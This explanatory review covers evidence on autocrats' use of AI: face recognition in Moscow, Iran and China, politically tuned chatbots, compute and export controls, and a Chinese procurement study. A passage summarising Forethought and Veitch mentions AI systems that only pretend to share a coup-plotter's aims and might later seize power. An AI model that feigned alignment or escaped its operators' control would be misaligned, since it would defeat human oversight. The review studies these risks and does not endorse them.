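# Autocratic AI capture: the evidence on state surveillance, censored language models and compute subsidies

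## What autocratic AI capture means and what would count as evidence of it

Autocratic AI capture occurs when rulers gain control over AI systems, or the firms and chips behind them, and use that control to weaken the checks on their power. It can include police cameras that recognise faces, chatbots that decline to discuss banned subjects, and governments deciding which companies get computing power. Researchers, journalists and courts have documented many such practices over the past decade, most thoroughly in China. It is much less clear whether these practices keep rulers in office.

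A case from Moscow illustrates the term. On 23 August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin rode the underground with a life-size cardboard figure of Konstantin Kotov, an activist then facing prison for repeated breaches of the rules on public events. Police monitoring the internet found photographs and a video of the protest on a public Telegram channel. Glukhin's name did not appear in the images, but the police identified him in less than two days and found his home address. On 30 August they arrested him at an underground station and, by his account, told him that the face-recognition cameras there had identified him. A court fined him 20,000 roubles, about 283 euros, for failing to give notice of his one-man demonstration. In *Case of Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Russia had violated his rights to private life and free expression.

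Much of the evidence in this field is indirect. In Glukhin's case, the Court had no official record that software had matched his face, because Russian law did not require the police to keep one. It inferred the match from the speed of the identification, which nobody explained in any other way, and from the government's response. The government cited the decree on cameras in the underground in its defence and never explicitly denied the allegation.

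Autocratic AI capture covers two directions of control. Rulers can gain control of the AI sector by owning stakes in developers, dictating what models may say, or handing out compute subsidies. These subsidies are public money, cheap power, equity or reserved capacity that lowers the cost of chips or computing for users the rulers choose. Rulers can also use AI to keep control of the state, as when police find the rulers' opponents with surveillance AI, which is software that identifies, tracks or scores people from images, messages or records. In writing on AI policy, "capture" usually means the reverse, that companies bend regulators to their interests. Wei et al. (2024), for instance, interviewed 17 experts about corporate influence on US policy for general-purpose AI.

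State support for AI and the use of AI for repression can occur separately. A government may fund data centres for growth or prestige and never use them against dissidents, while a police force may buy everything it needs from a private vendor. An older theory of liberalisation held that privatising state firms and opening the economy would make people less dependent on the government for jobs and credit, and so freer to organise against it. A writer interviewed in Fortune (2026) about their book on the subject starts from the puzzle that dictatorships are as repressive today as ever. If so, private ownership of an AI firm is poor evidence that rulers cannot use its products, and state ownership alone is poor evidence that they do.

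Autocratic capture is a narrower idea than AI-driven power concentration. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* bases the broader idea on a definition of power as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, even over resistance, and that actor could be a company. Despite the name, elected leaders can also attempt autocratic capture. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, separate authoritarian regimes from authoritarian practices and look for the practices in six systems from the United States, Britain, the Netherlands, Israel, China and Russia. Their marks of authoritarian control, none of which requires a one-party state, are executive monopoly over force, weakened oversight, safeguards that exist mostly on paper, control of information, intimidation before anyone has acted, and the exclusion of particular groups from political life.

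### Three claims that need separate evidence

It is easy to slide from "the police have this software" to "this software keeps the regime in power". Three different claims are involved:

1. **Capability.** The state has an AI system that can do the job in question.
2. **Political use.** Officials use the system against opponents, critics or protesters, or to control what people can read and say about politics.
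3. **Entrenchment.** The use causes a measurable fall in the chance that rulers are removed or constrained.

Contracts and installed equipment support the capability claim, but independent tests under working conditions are the best evidence for it. The claim is weaker if the equipment sits unused, the software fails on real footage, or human operators are doing the work credited to the software.

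Showing political use requires evidence that links a particular system to a political target, such as a police file, an internal manual, a court's finding or an account from inside the agency. Records showing that officers used the system only for ordinary crime would count against it, as would proof that an informant or a phone record led the police to the person. Footage alone is not enough. In *Eyes of Iran*, a father told the reporters Abdelilah and Métézeau (2026) that security forces traced his 13-year-old daughter after a bank's camera filmed him handing out protest leaflets. That is surveillance of a political target, but the security forces could have traced her without recognition software.

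Entrenchment is the hardest to show because it is a claim about what would have happened without the AI. Good evidence would compare similar places, or the same place before and after a system arrived, and find that challenges to rulers failed more often where or when the AI was in use, even after accounting for soldiers, money and informants. If accounting for those factors removed the difference, the claim would be weaker. *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* (Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues, 2026) describes AI as one layer in a larger apparatus of biometric databases, internet filters, device tracking, neighbourhood committees and local police stations. It is easy to mistake the effects of the whole apparatus for the effects of AI.

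Protest counts are hard to interpret. Freedom House's *Freedom in the World 2026* (2026) reports that its China Dissent Monitor logged nearly 1,400 protests and other acts of dissent in the third quarter of 2025, 45 percent more than a year earlier and the sixth consecutive quarter of year-on-year growth. Because of this rise, Carrozza and colleagues doubt that surveillance controls people as well as its reputation suggests, though they allow that it may suppress some dissent. Both could be true. A rise in disputes over wages and land is evidence against total control, but it doesn't measure the danger to the leadership, and nobody has observed how many protests China would have without the surveillance.

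Buying surveillance software proves little about how it is used, as the case of Mashhad, Iran's second city, shows. Abdelilah and Métézeau found from leaked contracts that the municipality had paid 3 billion rials, about 65,000 euros at the time, for a perpetual licence to face-recognition software. This is evidence that the city had the capability, but it isn't conclusive until somebody sees the software running. In December 2023 an Iranian journalist posted a photograph of a control screen from the city's metro and wrote that it displayed passengers' faces with their ages and genders. Neither the contract nor the photograph shows officers using the system to find a protester. Nima Fatemi, a cybersecurity researcher, told the reporters he assumed that the authorities were using Russian face-recognition software during the protests of January 2026, but nobody could verify this on the ground.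 Even if he is right, that would not show that the software helped the government survive. Early estimates in the same investigation are that the security forces killed more than 30,000 people in 48 hours, which could explain the government's survival without face recognition.

### How the technology works

Face recognition software finds a face in an image and converts it into a list of numbers. Developers train the software to produce more similar lists for two photographs of the same person than for photographs of different people. The system then compares the new list with those stored in a database, such as passport photographs or a police watchlist, and reports any stored face whose similarity exceeds a threshold that the operator sets. Lowering the threshold means the system misses fewer wanted people but produces more false positives, in which it flags the wrong person. A system that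 wrongly flagged one passenger in 10,000 would produce 100 false alarms a day on a metro that carries a million people daily.

Police can run the comparison live, on people walking past a camera, or later, on stored footage and pictures from social media. Glukhin alleged that they did both, searching the Telegram images to identify him and using live cameras to locate him. The matching step is the same whether the database holds murder suspects or government critics. INCLO, a network of civil liberties organisations, concludes from the Russian experience that the technology is only as safe as its database, which in authoritarian hands "fills with dissidents".

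A language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, consists of billions of numerical parameters, or weights. In pre-training, a developer adjusts the weights so that the model gets better at predicting the next fragment of text across an enormous collection of documents. If much of that collection is censored or state-produced, the model can pick up a political slant even if no one intended it, which is called inherited bias. In fine-tuning, the developer trains the model further on chosen examples and on ratings of its answers, which shapes its tone and what it declines to discuss. Developers can also filter content by removing documents before training, or by using separate software to block a user's question or delete an answer before the user sees it.

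Political tuning is the use of training or filtering by a developer to make a model's answers follow a state's rules on political speech, as China's rules on generative AI require. It can lead to a hard refusal, where the model declines to answer or its answer disappears, or to reframing, where the answer leaves out facts or adopts the state's account of them. Reframing is hard to use as evidence because inherited bias can produce the same sentence. Distinguishing tuning from inherited bias requires knowing how the developer trained the model, or at least comparing models carefully.

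Some developers keep their weights private and let customers use the model through a website or a paid API. These developers can see how people use the model, close accounts and publish what they find. Others release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. If a police agency runs such a model on its own machines, the developer cannot see how it is used or shut it off. Open weights also help critics of the state, who can run the model without any filter that the developer's website applies and retrain it to remove some of its political tuning.

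Training and running large models takes compute, or processing capacity, which comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres. These chips do huge numbers of simple multiplications at once and move data in and out of memory very quickly. Training a leading model can occupy tens of thousands of them for weeks or months. Advanced chips are scarce because few companies can design them and even fewer can make them. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the best ones, using lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds, and three companies supply nearly all of the high-speed memory the chips use. Face recognition takes far less compute. Moscow had it running live on more than 3,000 cameras by September 2017, according to the mayor's website, which the European Court of Human Rights cites. A shortage of advanced chips therefore limits a state's ability to build language models much more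 than its ability to recognise faces.

An export control is a rule that forbids the sale of listed goods or technology to listed buyers or countries, or requires the seller to get a licence first. Some American controls also cover goods made abroad with American technology, which allows the United States to restrict sales of chips made in Taiwan. In December 2024, the United States blacklisted NtechLab, the Russian company behind the software Iran bought. That kind of listing restricts what a company can buy from American suppliers, but does not directly stop it from selling its own product to a third country.

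### Counting autocracies

To judge whether AI helps autocrats, researchers must first decide which countries are autocracies, and most use one of two annual assessments. One, by the V-Dem Institute at the University of Gothenburg, draws on the judgements of more than 4,200 scholars and country experts. Its main index combines the quality of elections and freedom of speech and association with the strength of courts, legislatures and the rule of law. The institute's *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) counts 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025. Of the autocracies, 57 are electoral autocracies, which hold multiparty elections that are not free and fair, and 35 are closed autocracies, which do not hold multiparty elections for their top offices. Of the democracies, 31 are liberal democracies, with firm limits on executive power. Allowing for measurement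 error, the report puts the number of autocracies between 84 and 105.

Freedom House, an American advocacy and research organisation, scores each country from 0 to 4 on each of 25 indicators of political rights and civil liberties. Outside analysts propose the scores and expert advisers vet them, according to the Global Democracy Coalition's *Freedom in the World Report 2026*. The 2026 edition rates 88 countries Free, 48 Partly Free and 59 Not Free. For 2025, Freedom House rates India and Hungary Partly Free, while V-Dem classifies them as electoral autocracies, so a statistical result about "autocracies" can depend on which list its author used.

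Both schemes assess the rights people have, whatever tool a government uses to take them away, so neither measures repression by AI. A critic jailed after a face match counts the same as one jailed on an informant's word. The scales also have a minimum, so a government with many indicators already at zero could double its surveillance without changing its score. Freedom House notes that many indicators in the worst-performing countries are at zero. It gave China 9 points out of 100 for 2025, the same as the year before, while describing further steps to suppress dissent.

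A country's category is also not a reliable guide to which tools its police use. V-Dem classes both the United Kingdom and the United States as democracies. Police in London deployed live face recognition at a protest for the first time on 16 May 2026, according to Big Brother Watch's *Facial recognition technology used at London protest for the first time* (2026). Local activists around Minneapolis told the trade publication Biometric Update that immigration agents had told at least seven American citizens they were being recorded with face recognition.

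Freedom has declined globally as AI has spread, but that alone doesn't establish that AI caused the decline. Nord and colleagues find that the number of closed autocracies rose from 22 in 2019 to 35 in 2025. Freedom House attributes the largest declines of the past 20 years to wars, coups, the erosion of democratic institutions and crackdowns by authoritarian leaders. Leaders may have used AI in some of those crackdowns, but we can't tell which ones from Freedom House's scores.

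### Why the evidence is lopsided

Chinese government bodies publish large numbers of tenders and contract awards, which allowed economists to study police purchases of face recognition there. Many other states publish few such records. A source with knowledge of Iran's security technology told Abdelilah and Métézeau that the agencies there avoid public tenders and buy through shell companies, and the contracts became known only because of a leak. China's prominence in the literature thus reflects both how much surveillance it does and how much it publishes, and it is hard to tell how much each contributes. Comparative work has the same problem. Sania and colleagues chose their six systems partly because enough public documentation existed in English, and they acknowledge gaps in what outsiders can learn about covert systems. Scarce documentation on a Gulf monarchy is therefore weak evidence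 that it does little surveillance.

Vendors distort the record in a different way. NtechLab's promotional document claims that its software can pick a face out of a database of 500 million in under a second with "98% probability". A buyer can learn very little from that figure without the false positive rate and the test conditions. The company also advertises 400 major customers in 34 countries, and leaves Iran off its website. A researcher who relies on sales material will tend to overrate what the product can do and may miss some of the governments that have it.

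Exaggerating what a surveillance system can do can still have political effects. The European Court of Human Rights held that using face recognition to identify and arrest peaceful protesters could discourage others from demonstrating. People decide whether to demonstrate based on what they believe about the cameras, so even a system that performs badly in tests might keep some of them at home.

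## Theoretical arguments that AI entrenches autocrats, and arguments that it does not

AI might keep an autocrat in office by making people believe that cameras see everything. Writers who expect AI to entrench autocrats usually make a broader argument in three steps. First, AI makes opponents easier to find. Second, it lets rulers manage with fewer soldiers and officials, any of whom might refuse an order. Third, state spending on these tools strengthens the industry that builds them. Each step depends on premises that could be false.

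### How AI could entrench a ruler

Watching people used to take a great deal of labour. CNAS (2020), an American security think tank, compares AI surveillance with the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, and points out that software can read text messages and track people's movements without paid staff to do it. Police can also search stored footage long after the event. According to Global Voices' *How authoritarian states are building an international market for digital surveillance* (2026), the Russian authorities used surveillance footage to identify a pensioner in Astrakhan who had written "No to War" on buildings, and he received three years of restricted freedom. This doesn't establish that software found him, but few police forces would spend hours searching footage by eye for such a minor offence, and automation could make such cases routine.

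This argument holds only if a lack of information was limiting repression. If the police already know who the opponents are and leave them alone for some other reason, making them easier to find changes little. The software must also identify the right people, or at least enough of them.

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that AI could end dictators' dependence on soldiers and officials. Even a dictator needs people to fight for him, run the ministries and keep the economy going, and their ability to refuse limits what he can do. AI systems that could do this work and obeyed one person would remove that limit. He could defeat a strike by automating the strikers' jobs, and later replace the allies who had helped him. He wouldn't need to automate the whole army, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions that kept other forces from intervening. In one scenario, a military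 trains robots to follow both the law and the head of state without specifying which takes priority, and in some circumstances the robots carry out his illegal orders.

This step needs AI far more capable than today's, as Forethought acknowledges. Its analysis concerns systems that surpass the best human experts at tasks such as strategic planning and hacking, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers. Governments would have to put those systems into the army and the civil service, and the systems would have to obey. Most of the analysis is about how someone might seize power in a democracy or an autocracy, but the same systems would also help an incumbent stay in power.

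The step about industry is a feedback loop. Police contracts give a face-recognition company revenue, and perhaps government footage to train its software on. The company improves its product and the police buy the better version. This entrenches a regime only if the company learns something from police work that it would not have learned from commercial customers, and the improvement gives the state better political control. The company could just as well use what it learned to sell payment systems to shops. The loop also requires a domestic industry, which most autocracies lack at the frontier of AI. Economists have studied the loop mainly with Chinese procurement records.

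### The threshold argument

In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, the political scientists Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) give the most developed reply to the claim that AI makes searching for dissidents cheap. A system that looks for dissidents scores each person, and someone must set the score at which the police act. As in face matching, a lower threshold misses fewer real opponents but flags more innocent people. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this "the autocrat's calibration dilemma" and argue that better engineering cannot remove it. Officers can check every alert before anyone acts, but then the alerts pile up and the state loses much of the speed that made AI attractive.

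The dilemma is worse when real threats are rare. In their example, a system that is 99 percent accurate scans 1,000,000 people, of whom 10 are real threats. If that means the system flags 99 percent of threats and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else, it flags on average about 10 threats and 10,000 other people, so only about 0.1 percent of its flags are right.

Now suppose the system still catches 99 percent of threats but wrongly flags only 1 person in 100,000. It produces about 10 false flags alongside its 10 true ones, and about half of its flags are right. The threats are exactly as rare as before. If *p* is the share of threats in the population, *s* the share of threats that the system flags, and *f* its false positive rate, then:

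share of flags that are right = *sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

If threats are rare and the system catches nearly all of them, most of its flags are correct when the false positive rate, *f*, is lower than the share of people who are threats, *p*, and most are wrong when it is higher.

| False positive rate | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10 | 10,000 | 0.1% |
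| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 1,000 | 1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 10 | 1 | 91% |

Anastasopoulos and Lian write that no amount of processing power can change this arithmetic. The formula stays the same, but better software can lower *f*, so the result depends on the error rate as well as on how rare threats are. Their 99 percent figure is an illustration and does not come from measuring a real system. Even with better software, there can still be a trade-off between false flags and missed threats. Suppose the only way to lower *f* to 1 in 100,000 is to set a threshold so high that the system misses half the threats. The police then get 5 true flags and 10 false ones, and miss the other 5 opponents.

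The problem also depends on whom the system scans. If 10 of 1,000 senior officers are plotting a coup, a system with the original 99 percent accuracy would correctly flag about 10 officers and wrongly flag about 10 others. The problem is therefore much milder for a ruler who mainly fears his own generals than for one looking for dissidents in a whole city.

The list is still useful to the police, even though 99.9 percent of the names on it are wrong. About 1 person in 1,000 on the list is a threat, compared with 1 in 100,000 in the population. A team of 50 officers, each checking 20 names a day, would get through the list's 10,000 names in two working weeks, but they could not keep up if the system produced a new list every morning. False alarms are therefore a serious obstacle for a state that scans constantly or arrests everyone the software flags, and a smaller one for a state that uses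 the software to decide where to look first.

### Recognising a face and predicting dissent

Whether software can reach an error rate of 1 in 100,000 depends on the task. Two photographs either show the same person or they don't, so a developer can test face-matching software on millions of pairs and count the mistakes. One false match per million comparisons is plausible for clear, front-facing photographs, but much less plausible for masked people filmed from above in bad light.

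The number of false flags also depends on the size of the watchlist, because the software compares each passer-by with every face on it. At one false match per million comparisons, a watchlist of 10 faces falsely flags about 1 passer-by in 100,000. A watchlist of 10,000 faces falsely flags about 1 in 100, which is again 10,000 per million people. Police searching for a few named activists can therefore get usable results from software that would produce more false flags than they could handle if they loaded every petitioner in the province.

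Anastasopoulos and Lian grant that AI can identify known individuals in controlled settings and sort leads for human reviewers. They mainly dispute that it can find unknown opponents among millions of ordinary citizens, where the obstacles are harder to overcome with better engineering. If the police detain a woman because software predicts that she will join a protest, nobody finds out whether she would have gone. The police can't count that prediction as right or wrong, so it is hard to see how they could verify an error rate of 1 in 100,000, let alone improve on it.

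People also change their behaviour once they know what the software looks for. They invent slang, leave their phones at home and move conversations into private channels, so a model trained on last month's behaviour predicts this month's poorly. Face recognition has the same problem, though faces are harder to change than vocabulary. In Hong Kong, protesters used masks, umbrellas and laser pointers against cameras.

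The local officials who supply the data have a reason to hide incidents when the leadership demands stability and to exaggerate threats when it demands vigilance. Vendors overstate how reliable their products are. The model learns from all of this, and its scores look more objective than the reports behind them.

Repression may damage the data even when officials are honest. Crooked Timber's *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (2023) describes an older form of this problem, in which a ruler who punishes dissent teaches people to hide their opinions and then cannot tell what they think. That is why some regimes run opinion polls that only officials see. The political scientist Eddie Yang extends the point to machine learning. According to his abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), more repression leaves less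 information in the training data, which makes the AI perform worse. In his study of censorship software, accuracy fell most during crises, when a ruler most needs the software to work.

It is less clear that poor information endangers a ruler. *Is there really a dictator's dilemma?* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2026) models a regime so repressive that the opposition can't tell how popular the dictator is either. People who don't know how many others share their anger have less reason to risk a protest. Bad data may leave both sides uncertain about the ruler's support, while the ruler still controls the police.

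More capable AI might get around some of these problems by analysing what people say to each other instead of guessing from keywords and movements. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, has warned of systems that would interpret the world's electronic communications and identify dissent before it forms (IBTimes UK, *Anthropic Co-Founder Warns Superintelligent AI Could Fuel a 'Totalitarian Nightmare'*). Coded slang would offer little protection from a system that could interpret context. Such a system still couldn't monitor conversations held in person with no phone in the room, but organisers who rely on those conversations recruit slowly, which helps the ruler even if the system's predictions are poor.

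### When the ruler doesn't mind mistakes

The threshold argument assumes that false positives harm the ruler. According to Anastasopoulos and Lian, they waste police time, add to grievances, and show people that obeying the rules doesn't keep them safe. It is doubtful how much these problems would restrain a ruler who is content to jail innocent people.

Surveillance can deter opposition even when almost every flag is wrong. In the million-person example, a real opponent has a 99 percent chance of being flagged and anyone else has a 1 percent chance. If the police punished everyone flagged, nearly all of their victims would be innocent, yet each citizen would still be far safer staying out of politics. Deterrence depends on the gap between those two chances, which shrinks if opponents learn to evade detection or if the police start picking people up almost at random. But citizens don't see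 the error rates. They see neighbours punished for nothing, and might conclude that obedience is pointless even when it isn't.

Anastasopoulos and Lian's main example is the end of China's zero-Covid policy. Local officials enforced the rules too rigidly, protests broke out in several cities in November 2022, and on 7 December Beijing abruptly loosened the restrictions. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this cycle of tightening and sudden loosening "threshold whiplash". The episode shows that collective anger can overwhelm a system built to track individuals, but it is weak evidence about errors in detecting dissent, because the health codes were meant to classify infection risk and the economic cost of lockdowns was also pushing Beijing to change course. Officials in Henan reportedly turned bank depositors' codes red to stop a protest, but that was deliberate misuse rather than the result of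 a badly set threshold. Even after the concession on Covid, the authorities detained or put pressure on some of the protesters.

Iran fits the claim that false positives restrain rulers even less well. Anastasopoulos and Lian themselves attribute the government's survival in January 2026 to mass killing, not to its cameras, and a government willing to kill on that scale is unlikely to worry much about wrongful arrests. Mistakes probably matter more to rulers who depend on the people they might wrongly punish, such as officers, skilled workers or voters in an election the government could lose.

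### Whether fear works without accuracy

Surveillance can change behaviour without identifying anyone. This effect is usually compared to the panopticon, a prison that the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham designed so that a single guard could observe any inmate at any time. The inmates can't tell when the guard is looking, so they behave as though he always is. Global Voices applies the idea to stored footage, arguing that a state has less need to display force if its citizens know it can identify them later.

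Anastasopoulos and Lian agree that rulers benefit from exaggerated beliefs about AI, an effect they call a "panopticon bluff", but they expect it to wear off. Once people see the system fail, they may stop fearing it. The ruler may also have overestimated his support, because some people feigned loyalty out of fear.

Whether the bluff fails should depend on which mistakes people see. Someone thinking of joining a protest would be encouraged by seeing others protest in front of the cameras and go home unpunished, but not by seeing a wrongful arrest, which shows that the police are careless. Missed opponents therefore weaken the bluff more than innocent victims do, and a ruler who wants to preserve it has a reason to keep the threshold low.

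To support the claim that fear fades, Anastasopoulos and Lian cite research on "algorithm aversion", which found that people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes became less willing to rely on it. This finding may not apply to policing, because the people studied could choose whether to use the algorithm, while citizens have no say in whether the police use one.

A completely inaccurate AI surveillance system wouldn't deter people for long, because someone has to be caught occasionally and others have to hear about it. But those cases can come from informants or phone records and still add to the cameras' reputation. That makes it hard to attribute the resulting obedience to AI, even if people obey because they believe the AI works. In *The Authoritarian Risks of AI Surveillance*, Tokson (2025) interprets the evidence as suggesting that AI surveillance suppresses unrest, a claim that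 only statistical studies can test.

### Whether automation frees rulers from other people

Software can delete a post by itself, but a person has to arrest the protester it identifies, and Lian (2026) points out in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* that a regime's enforcers can shirk, defect or disobey. The argument that AI reduces a ruler's dependence on such people is an answer to this problem, and rulers have a motive to try it. Gunitsky (2026) explains in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* that the generals who are good enough to win a war are also best placed to stage a coup. Dictators therefore tend to promote loyal mediocrities, and their states are badly run as a result. He and the security expert Bruce Schneier think AI might help a ruler either watch his subordinates more closely or replace them.

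A state can monitor its officials without any great advance in AI, and the task is easier because they are few and already on file. China's Zero Trust system compared records from more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism. In 2019 local governments began to roll it back under pressure from the bureaucrats it monitored. Gunitsky suspects that it worked too well. If he is right, the obstacle was political, because the state still needed the people the software had exposed.

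Replacing officials and officers with AI is mostly an ambition so far. The prime minister of the United Arab Emirates announced in 2026 that AI agents would run half of federal government operations within two years. War on the Rocks' *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* links Xi Jinping's interest in military AI to his distrust of his commanders. Five of the six men he appointed to the Central Military Commission in 2022 are no longer on it. Yet the army's newspaper regularly publishes articles saying that a human commander must have the final say. It ran 45 of them in 2018 and 153 in 2025, a faster rise than in its coverage of AI overall. The articles don't show how the army uses AI, and they may be meant to reassure nervous officers, but they do show that full replacement is not official doctrine.

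Gunitsky's main objection is that automation makes the ruler depend on the people who build, maintain and retrain the systems, whose work he can't judge. He and Schneier call these engineers "digital praetorians", after the imperial guards who came to decide who ruled Rome. During a revolt, they could delay an alert by a few hours or let a camera feed fail, and the ruler wouldn't know why. The Kremlin seems to understand how hard such people are to replace. When IT specialists began leaving Russia after February 2022, it offered tech workers subsidised mortgages and deferments from conscription.

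Most autocracies would have to rent advanced AI from abroad, so a foreign supplier could cut off their access. Two American companies, OpenAI and Oracle, will operate the Emirates' flagship data centre. A ruler could avoid this risk by running an open-weight model on his own chips, though he would still need engineers to operate it.

An autocrat who uses AI for repression still depends on engineers, but a small group of engineers is easier to pay and watch than an army. Citizens could be worse off when a regime depends on a few hundred people rather than hundreds of thousands, because the smaller group is less likely to include relatives of protesters. In Forethought's scenario, AI could eventually do the engineers' work too. Gunitsky doubts that this will happen in the foreseeable future. Much of the disagreement about entrenchment depends on that forecast, which evidence from present-day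 surveillance cannot settle.

If AI did become that autonomous, the ruler might not control it. Forethought allows that someone could stage a coup with AI systems that only pretend to share his aims, and that these systems might later take power themselves. Veitch (2025), in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, argues that authoritarian states are as vulnerable as democracies to losing control of autonomous AI. He compares this to their inability to stop a market crash or keep pollution from crossing their borders. The analogy suggests that political toughness is no protection, but it doesn't explain how a particular system would escape its operators' control, and it has little bearing on a camera network that only matches faces. Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser on AI, says more modestly in GZERO Media's *Can the US beat China at AI?* that China may be overconfident about its ability to control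 the technology. The possibility of losing control undermines the premise that rulers can control AI, but citizens would not gain power if a ruler lost it to AI.

### What institutions change

Carrozza and colleagues argue that AI's effects depend on a state's existing capacity and the strength of its civil society. They expect established autocracies to gain less than governments that are still becoming autocratic. China spent decades building its network of local informants and officials before it added AI. A government without such a network can now buy important parts of a surveillance system ready-made. Once a government has connected its cameras to a national identity database, its successors may find them hard to remove.

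If Chinese control depends on neighbourhood committees and local police stations, a country that buys only the cameras should get much less from them than China does. The argument that AI entrenches autocrats is strongest where a modest advantage is enough, for example where a government needs to identify a few dozen organisers before a close election and has police competent enough to act on the names.

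Carrozza and colleagues also suggest that heavy surveillance may weaken the public trust that autocracies rely on. They cite research in which people with less trust in institutions were more likely to protest. That pattern fits their explanation, but the same grievances could lead people both to lose trust and to protest, even without surveillance.

Feldstein and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Disruptive Politics of AI* that AI gives autocrats scale, speed and efficiency, but also helps activists organise and expose corruption. How much activists gain depends on institutions. Evidence of corruption is more useful where newspapers can print it and courts can act on it, and an established autocracy has usually brought both under its control before it adopts AI.

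## Statistical studies of surveillance purchases, unrest and exports

Economists have used records of purchases and protests to test whether surveillance AI reduces unrest and whether police contracts strengthen the firms that make it. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) studied face recognition in China and found that police bought more of it after local unrest. Weather that usually goes with unrest had less effect on unrest where police already had a lot of the technology. The contracts also helped the sellers develop new software and start exporting. The evidence that unrest leads to purchases is fairly strong, but there is much weaker evidence that the purchases then reduce unrest, which matters most for the claim that AI entrenches rulers.

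For data on unrest, Beraja and colleagues used 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 from GDELT, a database that software compiles from news reports around the world. They searched 2,997,105 government procurement contracts from 2013 to 2019 for sellers on a list of 7,837 Chinese face-recognition firms, and found 28,023 contracts with police and other public security bodies. In one, from August 2018, a city police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that had to cover at least 30 million people. To measure innovation, they counted the new products and major upgrades that firms must register with a government ministry.

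A contract counts as an AI purchase if the seller is on a list of AI companies. The list includes hardware companies that also develop AI software, so some of the contracts may have paid mostly for equipment. The contracts also don't show whether officers ever used a system, or against whom.

### Police purchases after unrest

The study covers 344 prefectures, which are administrative areas between a province and a county in size. Its main equation is:

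AI(i, t+1) = β · Unrest(i, t) + α(t) + γ(i) + δ(t) · X(i) + ε(i, t)

The left-hand side is the amount of face-recognition AI that police in prefecture *i* bought in the quarter after quarter *t*. Unrest(i, t) is the number of reported events there in quarter *t*, and β measures how strongly purchases respond to unrest. The term α(t) controls for anything that affected the whole country in that quarter, such as a national surveillance programme, and γ(i) controls for fixed characteristics of each prefecture, such as its location. X(i) stands for economic characteristics such as GDP, population and government revenue, and δ(t) lets their influence change over time. The error term is ε.

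Beraja and colleagues estimate β at about 0.20, with a standard error of about 0.04. They express unrest and purchases in standard deviations, a measure of how much a quantity typically varies, so one standard deviation more unrest goes with 0.20 standard deviations more purchases in the next quarter. In raw numbers, roughly 18 more reported events go with roughly 0.7 more contracts. The average prefecture has only 2.4 events a quarter, so a rise of 18 is very unusual, and a few turbulent places probably account for much of the variation.

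The timing supports the idea that police were responding to unrest. Purchases were only slightly higher just before unrest, rose sharply in the quarter after it and then fell back. Police also bought more high-resolution cameras, which supply the footage the software needs. A year after police departments bought AI, they were hiring fewer officers, and more of the recruits went to desk jobs. These hiring changes make it less likely that officials bought the software only to look busy. They also fit the argument that AI lets rulers manage with fewer people, although the reduction was in patrol officers and the police still needed staff to interpret the results.

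### Weather as an instrument

Unrest and purchases could rise together even if neither caused the other. For example, if a large factory closes, laid-off workers might protest while theft also increases, and the police might buy face recognition because of the theft. Controlling for local GDP would remove only part of this problem. To isolate the effect of unrest, researchers need an instrument, which is something that makes unrest more or less likely but has no other influence on what the police buy.

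Beraja and colleagues use weather to test whether unrest leads police to buy face recognition. Weather can affect unrest by keeping people off the streets, making it harder to move police around, or causing hardship that people protest about, but it doesn't normally give police a direct reason to buy face recognition. If purchases follow the part of unrest that weather predicts, a hidden cause of both, such as a factory closure, is a less likely explanation.

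They started with 18 weather variables, such as rain, thunder, wind speed and visibility, and combined them with one another and with a record of whether unrest occurred elsewhere in China on the same day. They then used a statistical method called LASSO to select the combinations that best predicted local unrest. Using this prediction instead of the raw count of events, they estimated β at 0.35 to 0.38, depending on which prefecture characteristics they controlled for.

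The method depends on the weather affecting purchases only through local unrest. Storms might also damage the local economy and shrink police budgets, but controlling for local income and government revenue hardly changes the result. Another check found that weather alone did not predict purchases, but it did not strongly predict unrest either, so the instrument gets much of its power from the record of unrest elsewhere. That unrest might affect purchases directly, because officials who see protests in other provinces might buy software even if their own prefecture stays calm. The α(t) term removes any such reaction that all prefectures share. It would not remove a stronger reaction in, say, southern prefectures that also have more thunder in those months, and the check with weather alone cannot detect it.

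The size of the estimate also depends partly on chance. The procedure splits the data at random, chooses the weather variables on some parts and estimates the effect on others. A number called the seed determines the split, and Beraja and colleagues set it to 1. They report in a footnote that the median estimate over the first 100 seeds is 0.241, which is well below the published 0.38 and close to the 0.20 they found without the instrument. The direction of the effect looks more secure, since several other estimation methods also gave positive and statistically significant results. The data are public in the Harvard Dataverse, so other researchers can check how far the result depends on these choices.

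### Whether the software reduced unrest

Comparing unrest in prefectures with more and less AI would be misleading, because police buy more where they expect trouble. Beraja and colleagues instead tested whether the weather that usually goes with unrest had a weaker effect where police had already accumulated more AI:

Unrest(i, t) = β₁ · AIstock(i, t−1) + β₂ · Weather(i, t) + β₃ · Weather(i, t) × AIstock(i, t−1) + controls

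Here Weather is the amount of unrest that LASSO predicts, and the controls are the same kind as before. If police AI suppresses unrest, β₃ should be negative. In the simplest version, β₂ is 0.92 and β₃ is −0.23, so one standard deviation more AI reduces the effect of the weather by a quarter, from 0.92 to about 0.69.

That estimate is imprecise. The standard error on β₃ is 0.115, so the data are compatible with anything from almost no reduction to a reduction of about half. Beraja and colleagues ran the test with four sets of controls. The result is statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level with two of them, and only at the looser 10 percent level with the other two.

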